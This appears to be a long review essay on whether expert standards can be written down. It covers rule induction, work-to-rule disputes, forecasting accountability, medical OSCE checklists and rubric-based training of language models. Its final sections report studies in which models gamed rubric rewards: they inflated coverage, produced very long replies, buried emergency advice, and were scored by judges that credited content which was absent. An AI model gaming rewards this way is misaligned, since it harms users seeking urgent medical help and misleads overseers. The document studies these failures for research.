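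The network was more accurate than the student's own rules for all 14 students. The average squared error was 0.32 for the networks and 1.27 for the rules, so the rules were typically off by about a whole grade on a five-point scale. Even a weighted sum of the four marks did better than the rules for 13 of the students. The students could not accurately write down a standard they had used half an hour earlier. However, they had only one attempt, and Jacobsen's second attempt was much better than his first.

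### Can people who cannot state rules choose examples?

In the 1980s Bloomfield, in *Capturing expertise by rule induction*, doubted that collecting examples makes up for experts' inability to explain the basis of their expertise. He saw no reason to assume that such experts can put together an adequate set of examples, and a random set of old cases may not contain the ones that matter. He also worried about the descriptors, since an expert who relies on intuition may not know what she is responding to.

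He tried Expert-Ease, a commercial induction program, on ten points with whole-number coordinates X and Y. Each example recorded whether the point lay on the line Y = X. A person soon notices that the answer is yes whenever the two numbers are equal. The program had no descriptor for "equal", so it divided the plane into blocks of yes and blocks of no and classified any new point by the block it fell in.

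In *Some comments on rule induction*, Bratko and Michie replied that experts' ability to supply good examples was "not an assumption, but a regular empirical finding", and cited Jacobsen's score of 83 percent against the program's 99. On the line, they answered that no rule can do more than its descriptors allow, whether a person or a program writes it. Michie disclosed that he was a director of the company that sold Expert-Ease.

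Bratko and Michie have the stronger argument about soybeans. The pathologists' cases must have been good enough, because the induced rules worked on plants that were not among them. But success with soybeans doesn't show that induction will work in another field, and Bloomfield sensibly advised using it only where experts were confident that they could supply the important examples. The two sides hardly disagree about descriptors. Somebody has to name the features to look at, because induction cannot. Michie thought experts had "no trouble" with this, which is plausible for leaf spots and mildew. It is less plausible for Polanyi's example of Klaus Fuchs, who could recognise a man only from a film of him walking.

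### What mathematics tutors said and what they wrote

A language model can work without a list of descriptors because it can read what the experts wrote directly, as GPT-4o did with the tutors' replies.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*, developed the interview steps that Cho and colleagues used for comparison. They used cognitive task analysis, as Clark did with surgeons. Experienced teachers rewrote novice tutors' replies to children's mistakes, and each week they discussed with a researcher what they had noticed, how they wanted to react and why. Two teachers helped to develop the steps and two more checked them. The steps are to infer the type of error (such as "careless"), choose a strategy (such as "simplify the question") and identify the intention behind it (such as "motivate the student"), each from a menu.

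A tutor can't learn from the menus which option to pick, just as Ryle's chess player knew all the maxims but not which one fitted the position. Wang and colleagues had teachers rate replies on a scale from −2 to 2, where 0 meant no better than the novice's original. GPT-4 scored 0.51 without the steps and 0.83 when an expert had picked the options for that particular mistake. With options picked at random it scored 0.26, worse than without the steps. GPT-4 did just as well when it picked the options itself (0.84), so it could already do much of the choosing that the steps leave open.

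Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 conversations from the same collection, each with a novice's reply and an expert's, and asked it to work out the experts' thinking. In one condition it had to produce three steps, as in the interviews, and in another it could produce any number. For comparison, it also wrote guidance without seeing any conversations.

In the first study, GPT-4o replied to 122 new mistakes, both with each kind of guidance and without any. In the second, 456 people who had never tutored mathematics each read one kind of guidance, or none, and replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored all the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and those in the first study also for sounding human.

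| Guidance | Study 1: GPT-4o's replies, points above no guidance | Study 2: novices' replies, points below the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's own, without conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Steps from the interviews | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| From conversations, three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| From conversations, any number of steps | 0.72 | −0.09 |

The best guidance came from the conversations with no limit on the number of steps. It scored higher than the interview steps by about a quarter of a point in the first study and half a point in the second.

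The clearest gain was in how caring the replies were. Novices with this guidance scored 0.82 points closer to the experts on caring than novices with the interview steps, with no significant difference in usefulness. The first study found a similar pattern, with gains of 0.45 in caring and 0.17 in usefulness, the latter just short of significance. The gain in caring makes sense because the second of GPT-4o's eight steps is to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort and the last is to finish with encouragement, while the interview steps include encouragement only as one of about ten options. About 60 percent of the replies from novices with the eight steps opened with something like "Great job".

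Cho and colleagues take their results as support for Polanyi. But "start by saying something kind" can be put into words, and any of the four teachers could probably have said it. The researchers had asked them to make the replies more caring, but the three discussion questions were not about tone. Knowledge omitted in this way would be relational tacit knowledge in Collins's sense. General tutoring tips from two college websites did about as well overall as the eight steps in the first study. They did at least as well on caring but worse on usefulness, by 0.4 and 0.6 points. So the conversations added something specific to mathematics that general advice lacks, but it was not clearly more than the teachers had said in the interviews.

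It is also unclear how well GPT-4o judges replies. It rated the experts' own replies only 0.04 points above its unguided ones, and well below its best guided ones. The teachers who rated replies for Wang and colleagues gave the experts 1.02, more than any model and twice as much as unguided GPT-4. The two sets of ratings also differ in that the Minnesota team used a newer model and marked down replies that gave away the answer. When the team had eight experienced tutors rate 40 replies, their ratings agreed well with GPT-4o's on caring (a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less well on usefulness (0.54). GPT-4o's ratings are therefore good evidence that the guidance made replies kinder, but weak evidence that it made them better teaching.

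### A standard that the experts did not write

Premise 2 was that where nobody can state the procedure, nobody can state the standard. The soybean program and GPT-4o both produced a written standard from experts' behaviour, and it worked better than the one the experts had given. So when an expert can't state the standard, you can't conclude that no written standard is possible. It's unclear how much of the difference the experts were unable to state, given Jacobsen's second attempt and the kind words the tutors forgot to mention.

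The soybean result also counts against the weaker version of premise 3, that the judgments of people who can't state their standard are too unreliable to train on. If the pathologists had diagnosed similar plants differently, no set of rules could have matched their diagnoses in 97.6 percent of new cases.

But the pathologists' diagnoses were final answers. A learner could tell from them that "powdery mildew" was right, but not whether it made sense to ask about rainfall before looking at the leaves. MYCIN's rules had already shown that a good standard for judging answers can be a bad one for judging the steps that lead to them. The tutors' replies are closer to steps, since each is one move in a lesson, but the tutors were writing their own moves, not marking someone else's.

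### What experts do, or only what they will decide

Bloomfield asked whether an induced rule is a transcript of the expert's own rule or merely accounts for her competence. Psychologists had met this question much earlier. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, proposed describing a clinician's judgement J as a weighted sum of the facts about a patient:

J = A₁X₁ + A₂X₂ + … + AₖXₖ

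Each X is a numerical fact, such as a test score, and each A is the weight that best fits the clinician's past judgements. Hoffman counted the formula as an adequate description of the mental process if it predicted new judgements well, but by "mental process" he meant only "a set of intervening variables, nothing more". He took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy, where a paramorph has the same chemical composition as another crystal but a different structure.

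One of Hoffman's examples shows how much the formula can differ from the clinician's reasoning. Suppose her judgements correlate 0.4 with one test score and zero with a second, while the two scores correlate 0.707 with each other. The best-fitting weights are then 0.8 for the first score and −0.566 for the second. The second score would get that weight even if the clinician had never seen it. Hoffman proposed a different measure of importance that gives the second score zero, but you would have to know to look for the problem.

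The induced soybean rules have a similar oddity. The rule for purple seed stain can be satisfied in two ways, one of which requires only normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size. It omits discoloration, which a pathologist would almost certainly check. This shortcut can work as long as few other diseases in the collection affect the seeds but not the leaves, but a new disease with the same pattern could cause misdiagnoses.

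GPT-4o's eight steps don't match what the tutors did either. In one conversation, a child says that Mike, who had four cookies and ate three, has ten left. The expert wrote "Great try!" and suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike eats. That reply is too short to include all eight steps, which include checking the child's understanding and praising her progress at the end. GPT-4o seems to have combined things that different experts did at different moments into a plan for a whole conversation.

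A standard can differ from what experts do and still be good. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, set out the conditions under which a model of a professional's judgements predicts better than the professional. The model can do better by applying the same weights every time, while the professional's judgement varies from day to day. A supervisor judging work much like the examples may need only accurate prediction.

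A standard that only predicts experts' decisions is less reliable when used for training, because reinforcement learning can favour outputs unlike anything an expert ever produced. A model rewarded for acknowledging effort could open every reply with "Great job", including replies to a child who is guessing. Somebody then has to notice that the standard is wrong. Michie describes how, in his Edinburgh laboratory, the expert read the rules a program had induced and, where she disliked one, usually supplied new examples until it changed. This method requires an expert who can understand the rules, even if she couldn't have written them herself, and that isn't always possible. One induced program for a chess endgame, with 84 tests in it, was fast and accurate, but a chess master could make no sense of it.

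## Work-to-rule: what happens when people follow the written procedure exactly

Michalski's team tested its soybean rules in a program that had no other knowledge of plants. In some industrial disputes, by contrast, workers who have all the skill they need follow the written rules exactly and add nothing of their own.

Trade unions call this working to rule. The entry for *grève du zèle* in the Office québécois de la langue française's official dictionary of terms defines it as applying the instructions for a job to the letter, which slows the work down. It notes that some staff also refuse tasks outside their job description. Following a complete rulebook exactly would change nothing, so many people conclude from the frequent slowdowns that written procedures leave out part of what skilled staff know.

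### Scott's argument

The political scientist James C. Scott gave the best-known version of this argument in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), a book about why large government schemes such as Soviet collective farms failed. It runs roughly as follows:

1. When staff follow the rules exactly, production slows or stops.
2. So normal production depends on things the rules don't contain.
3. These are "informal practices and improvisations that could never be codified".
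4. So a scheme made only of written rules will fail unless people can add to it.

One of his examples is a long dispute at Caterpillar, the heavy equipment maker. Workers there went back to the procedures the company's engineers had written and dropped the quicker methods they had devised on the job.

Step 3 is a much stronger claim than step 2. A dispute can show that a rulebook lacks something, but not that nobody could add it. If the Caterpillar workers had devised a faster way to do a job, someone could probably have written at least some of it down.

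Scott himself gives an example of practical knowledge that people can put into general terms. According to legend, Native Americans told European settlers to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. Scott accepts that a botanist could replace this rule with a soil temperature at a given depth, but he objects that such formulas are hardly practical for a farmer.

Scott's argument is stronger for emergencies. Red Adair's team put out oil-well fires around the world, and each fire was different. Scott thinks half the skill in such work is knowing which rules of thumb to apply, in what order, and when to ignore them all, which is the kind of knowledge Ryle's chess player lacked.

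### New York, July 1968

On 3 July 1968 Michael Rock, president of PATCO, the American air traffic controllers' organisation, announced "Operation Air Safety", in which controllers would keep aircraft as far apart as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required. Rock said FAA supervisors had been breaking this standard to fit in more traffic, and that his members would now "go by the procedures in the manual".

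On 19 July, 1,927 aircraft around New York took off or landed late, some by as much as three hours, and the congestion spread to other major hubs. *FAA History Lesson* (Brown, 2007) reprints the FAA's entry for that day. The agency wrote that the slowdown had made the congestion worse, but that the root cause was an airport and control system too small for the summer's tourist traffic.

In June 1969 the FAA capped hourly flights at five busy airports, with 80 at Kennedy and 60 at La Guardia, and it later reported that the proportion of delayed aircraft had fallen substantially. This fits the FAA's explanation, but a cap would have helped under either one, because wider gaps between aircraft also reduce the number an airport can handle.

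The figure of 1,927, often the most striking number in accounts of working to rule, doesn't show how much the slowdown increased delays. That would require a comparison with the number of late aircraft on a similar day without a slowdown. Delays also look much the same whatever controllers do to cause them. In March 1970, about 3,000 controllers called in sick, and the FAA's *A Historical Perspective* records long delays and cancellations then too.

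The 1968 jam also doesn't show what knowledge the manual lacked. The manual gave a minimum distance, and everyone involved knew it. Perhaps experienced controllers could tell when a smaller gap was safe, which would be the kind of expertise Scott has in mind, or perhaps supervisors were taking risks.

### Ontario's schools

Test results offer a better chance of measuring the effects of work-to-rule. Johnson (2011), in *Do Strikes and Work-to-Rule Campaigns Change Elementary School Assessment Results?*, used Ontario's Grade 3 and Grade 6 tests from 1998/99 to 2003/04. Over those years, more than 10 percent of schools had a work-to-rule campaign and about 5 percent had a strike or lockout. Strikes were associated with large falls in achievement at disadvantaged schools.

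Other estimates for full stoppages are smaller. Johnson, in *Collateral Damage*, found a strong effect in Grade 6 but perhaps none overall in Grade 3, apart from mathematics. *Industrial Actions in Schools*, which compared growth in test scores and controlled for fixed differences between year groups, found that strikes in Grade 2 or 3 had a small average effect, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If closing a school can affect scores so little, these tests are an insensitive measure of what is lost during a work-to-rule.

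The Ontario campaigns would be weak evidence about written procedures in any case, because the teachers were not teaching lessons exactly as a manual described. Johnson (2015) describes the campaigns as the withdrawal of many activities that teachers normally carry out. In a 2019 campaign, teachers skipped certain meetings and left out report-card comments, and nobody expected pupils' learning to suffer, according to Sarnia News Today's *Work to rule starts at public schools across Ontario* (2019). They also held up the province's standardised tests, as teachers had in 2015, when Johnson complained that testing itself might become a casualty of the dispute.

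Sometimes officials could not say whether a work-to-rule had raised or lowered spending. When a British MP asked what one by hospital engineers had cost the health service, the minister replied that linen had cost more but that hospitals had been unable to carry out some planned spending. He said the net effect was "by no means clear-cut" (Hansard, 1978).

### Other reasons why work slows down

Much of the loss in these disputes comes from people doing less. In 1992, the union at Caterpillar planned to "work by the book", in what seems to be the dispute Scott mentions. The Los Angeles Times' *Workers at Caterpillar Lost a Battle, but the War Goes On* quotes a union leader who expected members to do "only the work they must to save their jobs". The public-service union UNISON has told health staff to follow safety protocols strictly, but the same list tells them to refuse unpaid hours and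 not to cover for missing cleaners and porters. A ward that runs badly under those instructions may lack labour rather than knowledge.

Staff can also choose the reading of a rule that does the most damage. In 1972 British railway unions told their members to observe the rulebook strictly. One rule required drivers to satisfy themselves that the engine was in proper order. Doorey (2011), in *The TTC and "Work to Rule"*, points out that a driver can be satisfied quickly or slowly. If every driver takes his time, the timetable collapses. The drivers also ignored another rule, mentioned in the summary of the resulting court case, *Secretary of State for Employment v ASLEF (No 2)*, which required staff to make every effort to prevent avoidable delay.

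Lord Denning, one of the judges, said the railway came to a halt only when staff read the rules unreasonably. He was making a legal argument, and Doorey thinks the court favoured the employer, but Denning's point still weakens Scott's inference. The rulebook was apparently good enough for drivers who wanted the trains to run. Those drivers still had to know how thorough a check should be, though, and "reasonable" is hard to define in a rulebook.

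Some rules require more than managers normally expect. *Working to Rule Builds Pressure from Within* (Labor Notes, 2005) describes telephone technicians who stopped using fire escapes and customers' ladders because company rules forbade it. They also fixed cables to outside walls with a ring every 18 inches, as the company recommended, although technicians often skipped this on brick because it meant fetching a special hammer. A company may write such rules partly so that it can blame the technician if someone falls. When following them makes the work take longer, the technicians' normal practice may differ from the rules only by shortcuts that the company tolerates.

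After all this, some missing knowledge probably remains. The IWW, a radical union, tells a story about Austrian postal workers who obeyed a rule to weigh every item of mail, when normally they let some through unweighed. The story has no date or figures, but it shows how small the missing knowledge may be. "Weigh an item only if you can't tell whether it's light enough" would repair the rule. A clerk would still have to recognise a light letter. She might not be able to say how she does it, but she could do it reliably, and anyone could check her with a scale.

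Work-to-rule is good evidence that rulebooks are incomplete. It is weak evidence that no rulebook could be complete, because much of what rulebooks leave out looks like Collins's relational tacit knowledge, which people could have written down but hadn't taken the trouble to.

### Judging people by their method or by their results

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the participants have no dispute with the people who wrote the rules. Psychologists distinguish process accountability, where you must justify how you reached a decision, from outcome accountability, where you answer only for how it turned out. *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, 2017) describes two mistakes people can make when conditions change: sticking too closely to the rules and straying too far from them.

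Earlier laboratory work had mostly favoured process accountability. People who expected to explain their reasoning tended to think more carefully, while those held accountable for results were more likely to persist with a failing choice. But most of these experiments lasted a single session and used tasks for which the researchers already knew the best method.

Philip Tetlock and his colleagues ran a much longer test inside a forecasting tournament from August 2014 to June 2015. Some 1,850 people took part. They answered up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date, and could change their forecasts until each question closed. Everyone in the main comparison first took a 90-minute course in good forecasting practice, which covered things like looking up how often similar events had happened before. The researchers then randomly assigned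 them to one of three scoring schemes:

- **Outcome:** forecasters received scores for accuracy alone.
- **Process:** forecasters received a monthly score out of 100 for their method. Half came from counts of things that had gone with accuracy in earlier years, such as how often people updated forecasts and how many links they included in their explanations. The other half came from trained forecasters, about 11 for each explanation, who rated how useful it was and how well it applied the course.
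- **Hybrid:** accuracy and method counted equally.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities. If you give an event a 75 percent chance and it happens, you score (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2.

| Scoring scheme | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings of a comment that led the reader to change a forecast |
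|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

The outcome group forecast best and the process group worst. For individual forecasters the gap was only about 0.02, and it disappeared on another measure of accuracy. The gap was larger for questions later in the season, which suggests that people scored on results were learning something that people scored on process weren't. Individuals in the hybrid group did about as well as those in the outcome group.

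Process accountability did better at getting people to explain themselves. The researchers expected forecasters who had to defend their thinking to put more of their tacit knowledge into words, and these forecasters' comments did persuade more readers to change a forecast. When readers changed a forecast, it became more accurate 85 percent of the time, but the average improvement was no greater than with comments from the other groups.

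In all three groups, forecasters who reported using the course's methods more were also more accurate. Yet the group with the strongest reason to use them did worst. Rewarding a habit can be a mistake even when the habit is a good sign of skill among people who adopt it because it helps. The researchers had three years of data on what good forecasters did to guide their choice of measures.

Their guidelines may still have been too weak for a fair test. In one side comparison, trained forecasters scored 0.28 and untrained ones 0.27, although training had helped in previous years. The questions also suited outcome scoring, because each had a clear answer within months. Ought bases its case for process supervision on tasks where the answer takes decades or never comes. Accountability of either kind may also have no effect. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a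 dissertation that Tetlock supervised, found that accountability generally failed to improve judgement on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made it worse.

### A model without a grievance

A language model scored only on a written standard gets no credit for anything the standard omits. Good habits from earlier training may survive, but training will tend to remove a habit if dropping it makes room for something that raises the score. The model can then satisfy every criterion and still answer badly, even though, unlike workers in a pay dispute, it has no reason to obstruct its employer.

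Keeping the criteria secret would help less with models than with people. Tetlock's forecasters knew roughly how the researchers calculated their process scores but not which actions counted. Over many attempts, training reinforces whatever raises a model's score, including extra links in an explanation, even if the model is never given the criteria.

The railway dispute also shows a problem with judging steps one at a time. A supervisor who watched one driver spend twenty minutes on his engine would have seen him break no rule, and might have thought him conscientious. Lord Denning could point to the unions' instruction as evidence of what the drivers intended. With a model there may be no such instruction, and poor results may be the only sign of trouble. This is a reason to score results as well as steps wherever results are available, as the hybrid scheme did with little or no loss of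 accuracy.

Where there is no independent measure of the result, the supervisor needs to be free to object to a step that breaks no written rule. Railway managers could tell that something was wrong during a work-to-rule without defining a reasonable engine check, but they could also check the trains against a timetable.

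## Medical checklists, for doctors and for language models

Medical schools have long had to choose between grading students with a written checklist and using an examiner who can fault anything. In practical examinations, examiners often score the same performance both ways, so researchers can see where the scores disagree. Since 2025, AI developers have trained language models using similar checklists, with a second model grading the work against each item. Poor work sometimes scores high on a checklist, but not always because experts failed to say what good work is.

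### Experienced doctors with low scores

In an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, candidates move through a circuit of short stations. At many of them, an actor plays a patient, and the candidate has a few minutes to interview or examine him while an examiner watches. A checklist breaks the task into items that the candidate either did or didn't do, such as "asks about appetite". Examiners may also give a global rating.

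In *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*, Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) used both a checklist and global ratings to score 14 medical students, 14 residents (qualified doctors still in training) and 14 family physicians. Each participant interviewed two actors playing patients with psychiatric complaints, for 15 minutes per interview. The family physicians got the best global ratings and the worst checklist scores. Using the checklist score as a reward would have trained them to interview more like students.

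Doctors who ask fewer questions score lower on a checklist. Suppose an actor plays a man with depression and the checklist has 20 questions. A student who has learned the list asks 17 of them and scores 85 percent. An experienced doctor hears early on that the man stopped sleeping when his wife died. She asks seven questions that follow from this, including whether he has thought about suicide, and lets him talk for the rest of the time. She scores 35 percent. Perhaps none of the other 13 answers could have changed her mind, but she loses as many marks as if she had forgotten to ask. GUIDON made a similar mistake when it rejected a reasonable early hypothesis.

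You could try to repair the list by adding conditions, such as "ask about appetite unless the diagnosis is already clear". But then the examiner has to judge when a diagnosis is clear, which is much of what the list was supposed to spare him. In a follow-up, *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002) reviewed videotapes of students, residents and family physicians to find out how experts' interviewing differs. They were looking for a description that an outsider could write, even if the doctors could not have given it themselves.

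Checklists also record whether someone performed a step but not how well, so a novice who performs every step badly can get the same ticks as an expert. For this reason, *Skill Proficiency is Predicted by Intubation Frequency of Emergency Medicine Attending Physicians*, which tested doctors on putting a breathing tube into the windpipe, added a scale for qualities such as coordination, grace and timing.

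The 1999 result needs some caution, because a high global rating doesn't prove that a patient would have done better. An examiner may also recognise an experienced doctor by her manner and rate her higher for it. And there were two psychiatric stations, each with its own checklist, and either checklist could have been poor.

### How common the pattern is

In 2019 Wood and Pugh noted that medical educators had turned this finding into a doctrine, based largely on the evidence from those two stations. Wood and Pugh tested it on internal medicine residents in their first four years of training, using 27 stations from three examinations. At only one station, the ratings rose with training while the checklist scores did not. At 13 stations, both rose equally.

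That is good evidence against a general rule that checklists miss expertise. It doesn't quite contradict the 1999 study, because Wood and Pugh's most senior candidates were still residents, while the low scorers in the earlier study were practising physicians, who may skip more questions.

*Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE* (Homer, Fuller and Hallam, 2020) cites a 2015 review by Ilgen and colleagues of 45 studies, which found the evidence for checklists stronger than people had thought. On average, checklist scores and global ratings correlated at 0.76. Examiners agreed with one another about equally well on both, with reliabilities of 0.81 for checklists and 0.78 for ratings.

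The reliability figures are relevant to the weaker version of premise 3, the worry about inconsistent judges. Examiners who gave an overall impression were almost as consistent as examiners who ticked items on a checklist. Some of the overall rating scales had a few broad headings, so the examiners using them had some written guidance.

*Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* compared three ways of scoring 144 residents. The detailed checklist correlated only 0.19 with the examiners' global rating, while a scale of nine broad competencies correlated 0.85. Knowledge test scores correlated weakly but significantly with the global rating and the nine-item scale, but not with the checklist. In this study, written criteria came close to the examiners' overall judgement only when they were broad.

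### Weighting and grouping the items

Modern OSCEs no longer give every item one mark. At Leeds, where Homer and colleagues work, a typical station has about 13 items, and the important ones carry more marks. Examiners also score some groups of small actions as one item, which Homer and colleagues call chunking. For example, they rate "prescribing" as inadequate, adequate or excellent.

Researchers rescored the results of a real final-year examination, replacing the weighted marks with simple ones, mostly 1 for done and 0 for not done. Only eight candidates, or 3 percent, would have had a different result. But the researchers estimated that these eight made up about 30 percent of the borderline candidates, for whom the scoring matters most. The weighted scores also agreed better with the examiners' global grades than the simple scores did.

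This didn't isolate the effect of weighting, because the simple marks also removed credit for partly completed items. It also didn't test chunking, because both versions used the same groups. Another way to improve a checklist is to keep only items that help to separate competing diagnoses, so that experts don't lose marks for skipping uninformative questions. *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists* (Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues, 2014) cites earlier research in which such lists gave more generalisable scores than lists of everything a thorough doctor might do.

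For all of these repairs, somebody has to decide which items matter, or which belong together. The people who wrote the Leeds stations could evidently do that.

### Turning a checklist into a reward

Language models now undergo the same kind of examination. OpenAI's HealthBench consists of 5,000 health conversations with criteria for judging the model's reply. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physicians wrote 48,562 criteria.

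*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) covers law and finance, with 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria written by 182 professionals. Each criterion has a weight between −10 and 10, with negative weights for things an answer should avoid. Other experts then reviewed the criteria and agreed with 93.9 percent of them. So professionals can state criteria that other experts accept, though agreement on each item doesn't show that the list is complete.

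Applying the criteria was harder and, as Ryle argued of written standards, took judgment. When pairs of experts marked whether answers met the criteria, their agreement was only 0.59 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other.

Rubric-based reinforcement learning uses such lists for training. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe a typical version:

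1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question.
2. A second model, the judge, marks each criterion 1 if an answer meets it and 0 if not.
3. A formula combines the marks into one reward for each answer.
4. Training makes the answers that scored above the average of the 16 more likely, and the others less likely.

The usual formula is a weighted sum, divided by the total weight so that a perfect answer gets 1:

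reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each w is the weight of one criterion and each s is the judge's mark for it. Gunjal and colleagues gave "essential" criteria a weight of 1, "important" ones 0.7, "optional" ones 0.3, and those for avoiding a known pitfall 0.9.

The judge normally reads the finished answer and not any hidden reasoning behind it, so a model could reason badly and still meet every criterion. Rubric-based training is therefore not process supervision in the strict sense, but both need someone to say what makes a part of the work good. Some researchers also apply rubrics to individual steps, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) mentions a rubric that penalises spurious steps in mathematical reasoning.

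### How easy items pay for a missed emergency

Suppose a woman writes that she has crushing chest pain that spreads down her left arm. The rubric has six criteria, and the model produces three answers. Answer A is two sentences long. Answer B is informative but never tells her to get help. Answer C covers everything but puts the advice to call an ambulance at the end of a long essay.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
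|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to call an ambulance now | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mentions a possible heart attack | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Names two less serious causes | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Describes the tests a hospital might do | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suggests listing her medicines | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Advises her not to smoke | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Reward, items added up** | 30 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| **Reward, items in pairs** | 30 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1.00 |

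Under the weighted sum, B gets 20 points out of 30 and A gets 16. B leaves out the ambulance but makes up for it with points from the easy items, so training would push the model towards B.

The last row groups the criteria in pairs from the top, and a pair counts only if the answer meets both. B now also loses the six points it had earned for mentioning a heart attack, so A comes out ahead. But the score is still the sum of the pairs, so one more pair of easy criteria that only B met, worth four points, would put B ahead again, by 18 points to 16 out of 34.

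Answer B scores well because of how the criteria were combined, but answer C gets full marks under either formula and would under any choice of weights. C leaves the urgent advice to its last paragraph, which a frightened reader might never reach. It loses no marks for this because the rubric has no criterion about putting urgent advice first.

### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studies these two problems in medicine. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on medical questions with 20 to 30 criteria each. A program, rather than physicians, generated the criteria used in training.

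Two scores measured the result. Rubric coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each conversation, which resemble the ones used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on. These measure whether the reply gives the right decision for that user, for example by clearly stating an emergency referral.

Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0 and the answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion was that a referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

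The researchers found the incentive before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 cases and recalculating the reward on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as merely rewording an answer could change it.

They then changed one thing at a time and retrained the model. The last column of the table shows how much of the 28.1-point loss in appropriateness each change recovered.

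| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | |
| Criteria added up | 32.1 | 26.0 | |
| Added up, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 4% |
| Added up, with new weights | 32.0 | 25.3 | none |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 | 32% |
| Same criteria, judged as a whole | 34.9 | 36.7 | 38% |
| Groups rewritten, with conditions for failure | 35.0 | 36.8 | 38% |

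As in the chest-pain example, a group counted only if the answer met all its criteria. For "judged as a whole", the judge read the full list and gave the answer a single score from 1 to 10. The criteria kept the same wording in both cases, so the improvement came from how the marks were combined.

The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria and subtracted marks for needless tests, but neither change helped. In the chest-pain example, tripling the weight of calling an ambulance would put A ahead of B. It would do nothing about C, and the trained model often behaved like C. In one reply, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

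A large loss remained after every repair, and even the best result in the table is 17.3 points below the untrained model. Part of the reason is that the reward still adds the group scores together. One rubric, for a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, had four groups with weights of 59, 118, 36 and 20. An answer could fail the emergency group completely and still earn 75 percent of the reward.

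### A model did the scoring

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, produced the scores in the table, and no clinician read the trained models' answers. The researchers checked DeepSeek-V4-Pro against physicians' earlier judgements of other answers. It scored 0.62 for agreement with those judgements, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. The gap was wider on complex responses, where the model scored 0.45 and the average physician 0.57.

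The size of the loss depends heavily on the judge. With GPT-5.6-luna, a harsher judge, the fall was from 33.7 to 14.4, and judging the criteria as a whole again recovered a little under two-fifths of it. With Doubao-lite, the fall was only 8.2 points, and judging the criteria as a whole recovered nearly all of it. Doubao-lite is from the same family as the judge used in training and probably misses some of the same faults. By all three judges' scores, adding up the criteria made the answers less appropriate, and judging the criteria as a whole helped.

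DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna also compared pairs of answers without seeing any criteria. When they had a clear preference, they chose the untrained model's answer 66 and 94 percent of the time, respectively. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had already found the same reversal in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their judges preferred the trained model on 86 percent of medical questions with the rubric, and the untrained one on 78 percent without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

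Judges also make the mistake of giving credit for things that aren't in the answer. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for some criterion and had another model remove everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini still awarded the credit 82 percent of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 70 percent, even though the criterion was written down. Fan and Yoon's remedy includes asking the judge separately whether the required content is present and whether anything supports it, and using the lowest score.

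Better judges help a good deal. Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that a model had just learned to satisfy and measured the share that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. That share grew from 39 to 65 percent during training when GPT-4o-mini was the medical training judge, but stayed between 15 and 21 percent with a stronger judge. The reversal in overall quality still happened with the stronger judge.

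### Rubrics that improved models

Other experiments in 2026 found clear benefits, including some that simply added up the criteria met. Mehta and colleagues, at the data company Surge AI, had experts write about 1,000 tasks, such as scheduling problems and business documents, each with 10 to 40 criteria. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 900 of the tasks, using the fraction of criteria met as the reward.

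After training, the model met 73.4 percent of the criteria on tasks held out from training, up from 57.9 percent. A model about 60 times larger, without this training, met 73.9 percent. The smaller model also improved by 8.4 and 10.1 percentage points on two outside tests of following instructions. The researchers trained it only once, so the exact gains could differ in another run.

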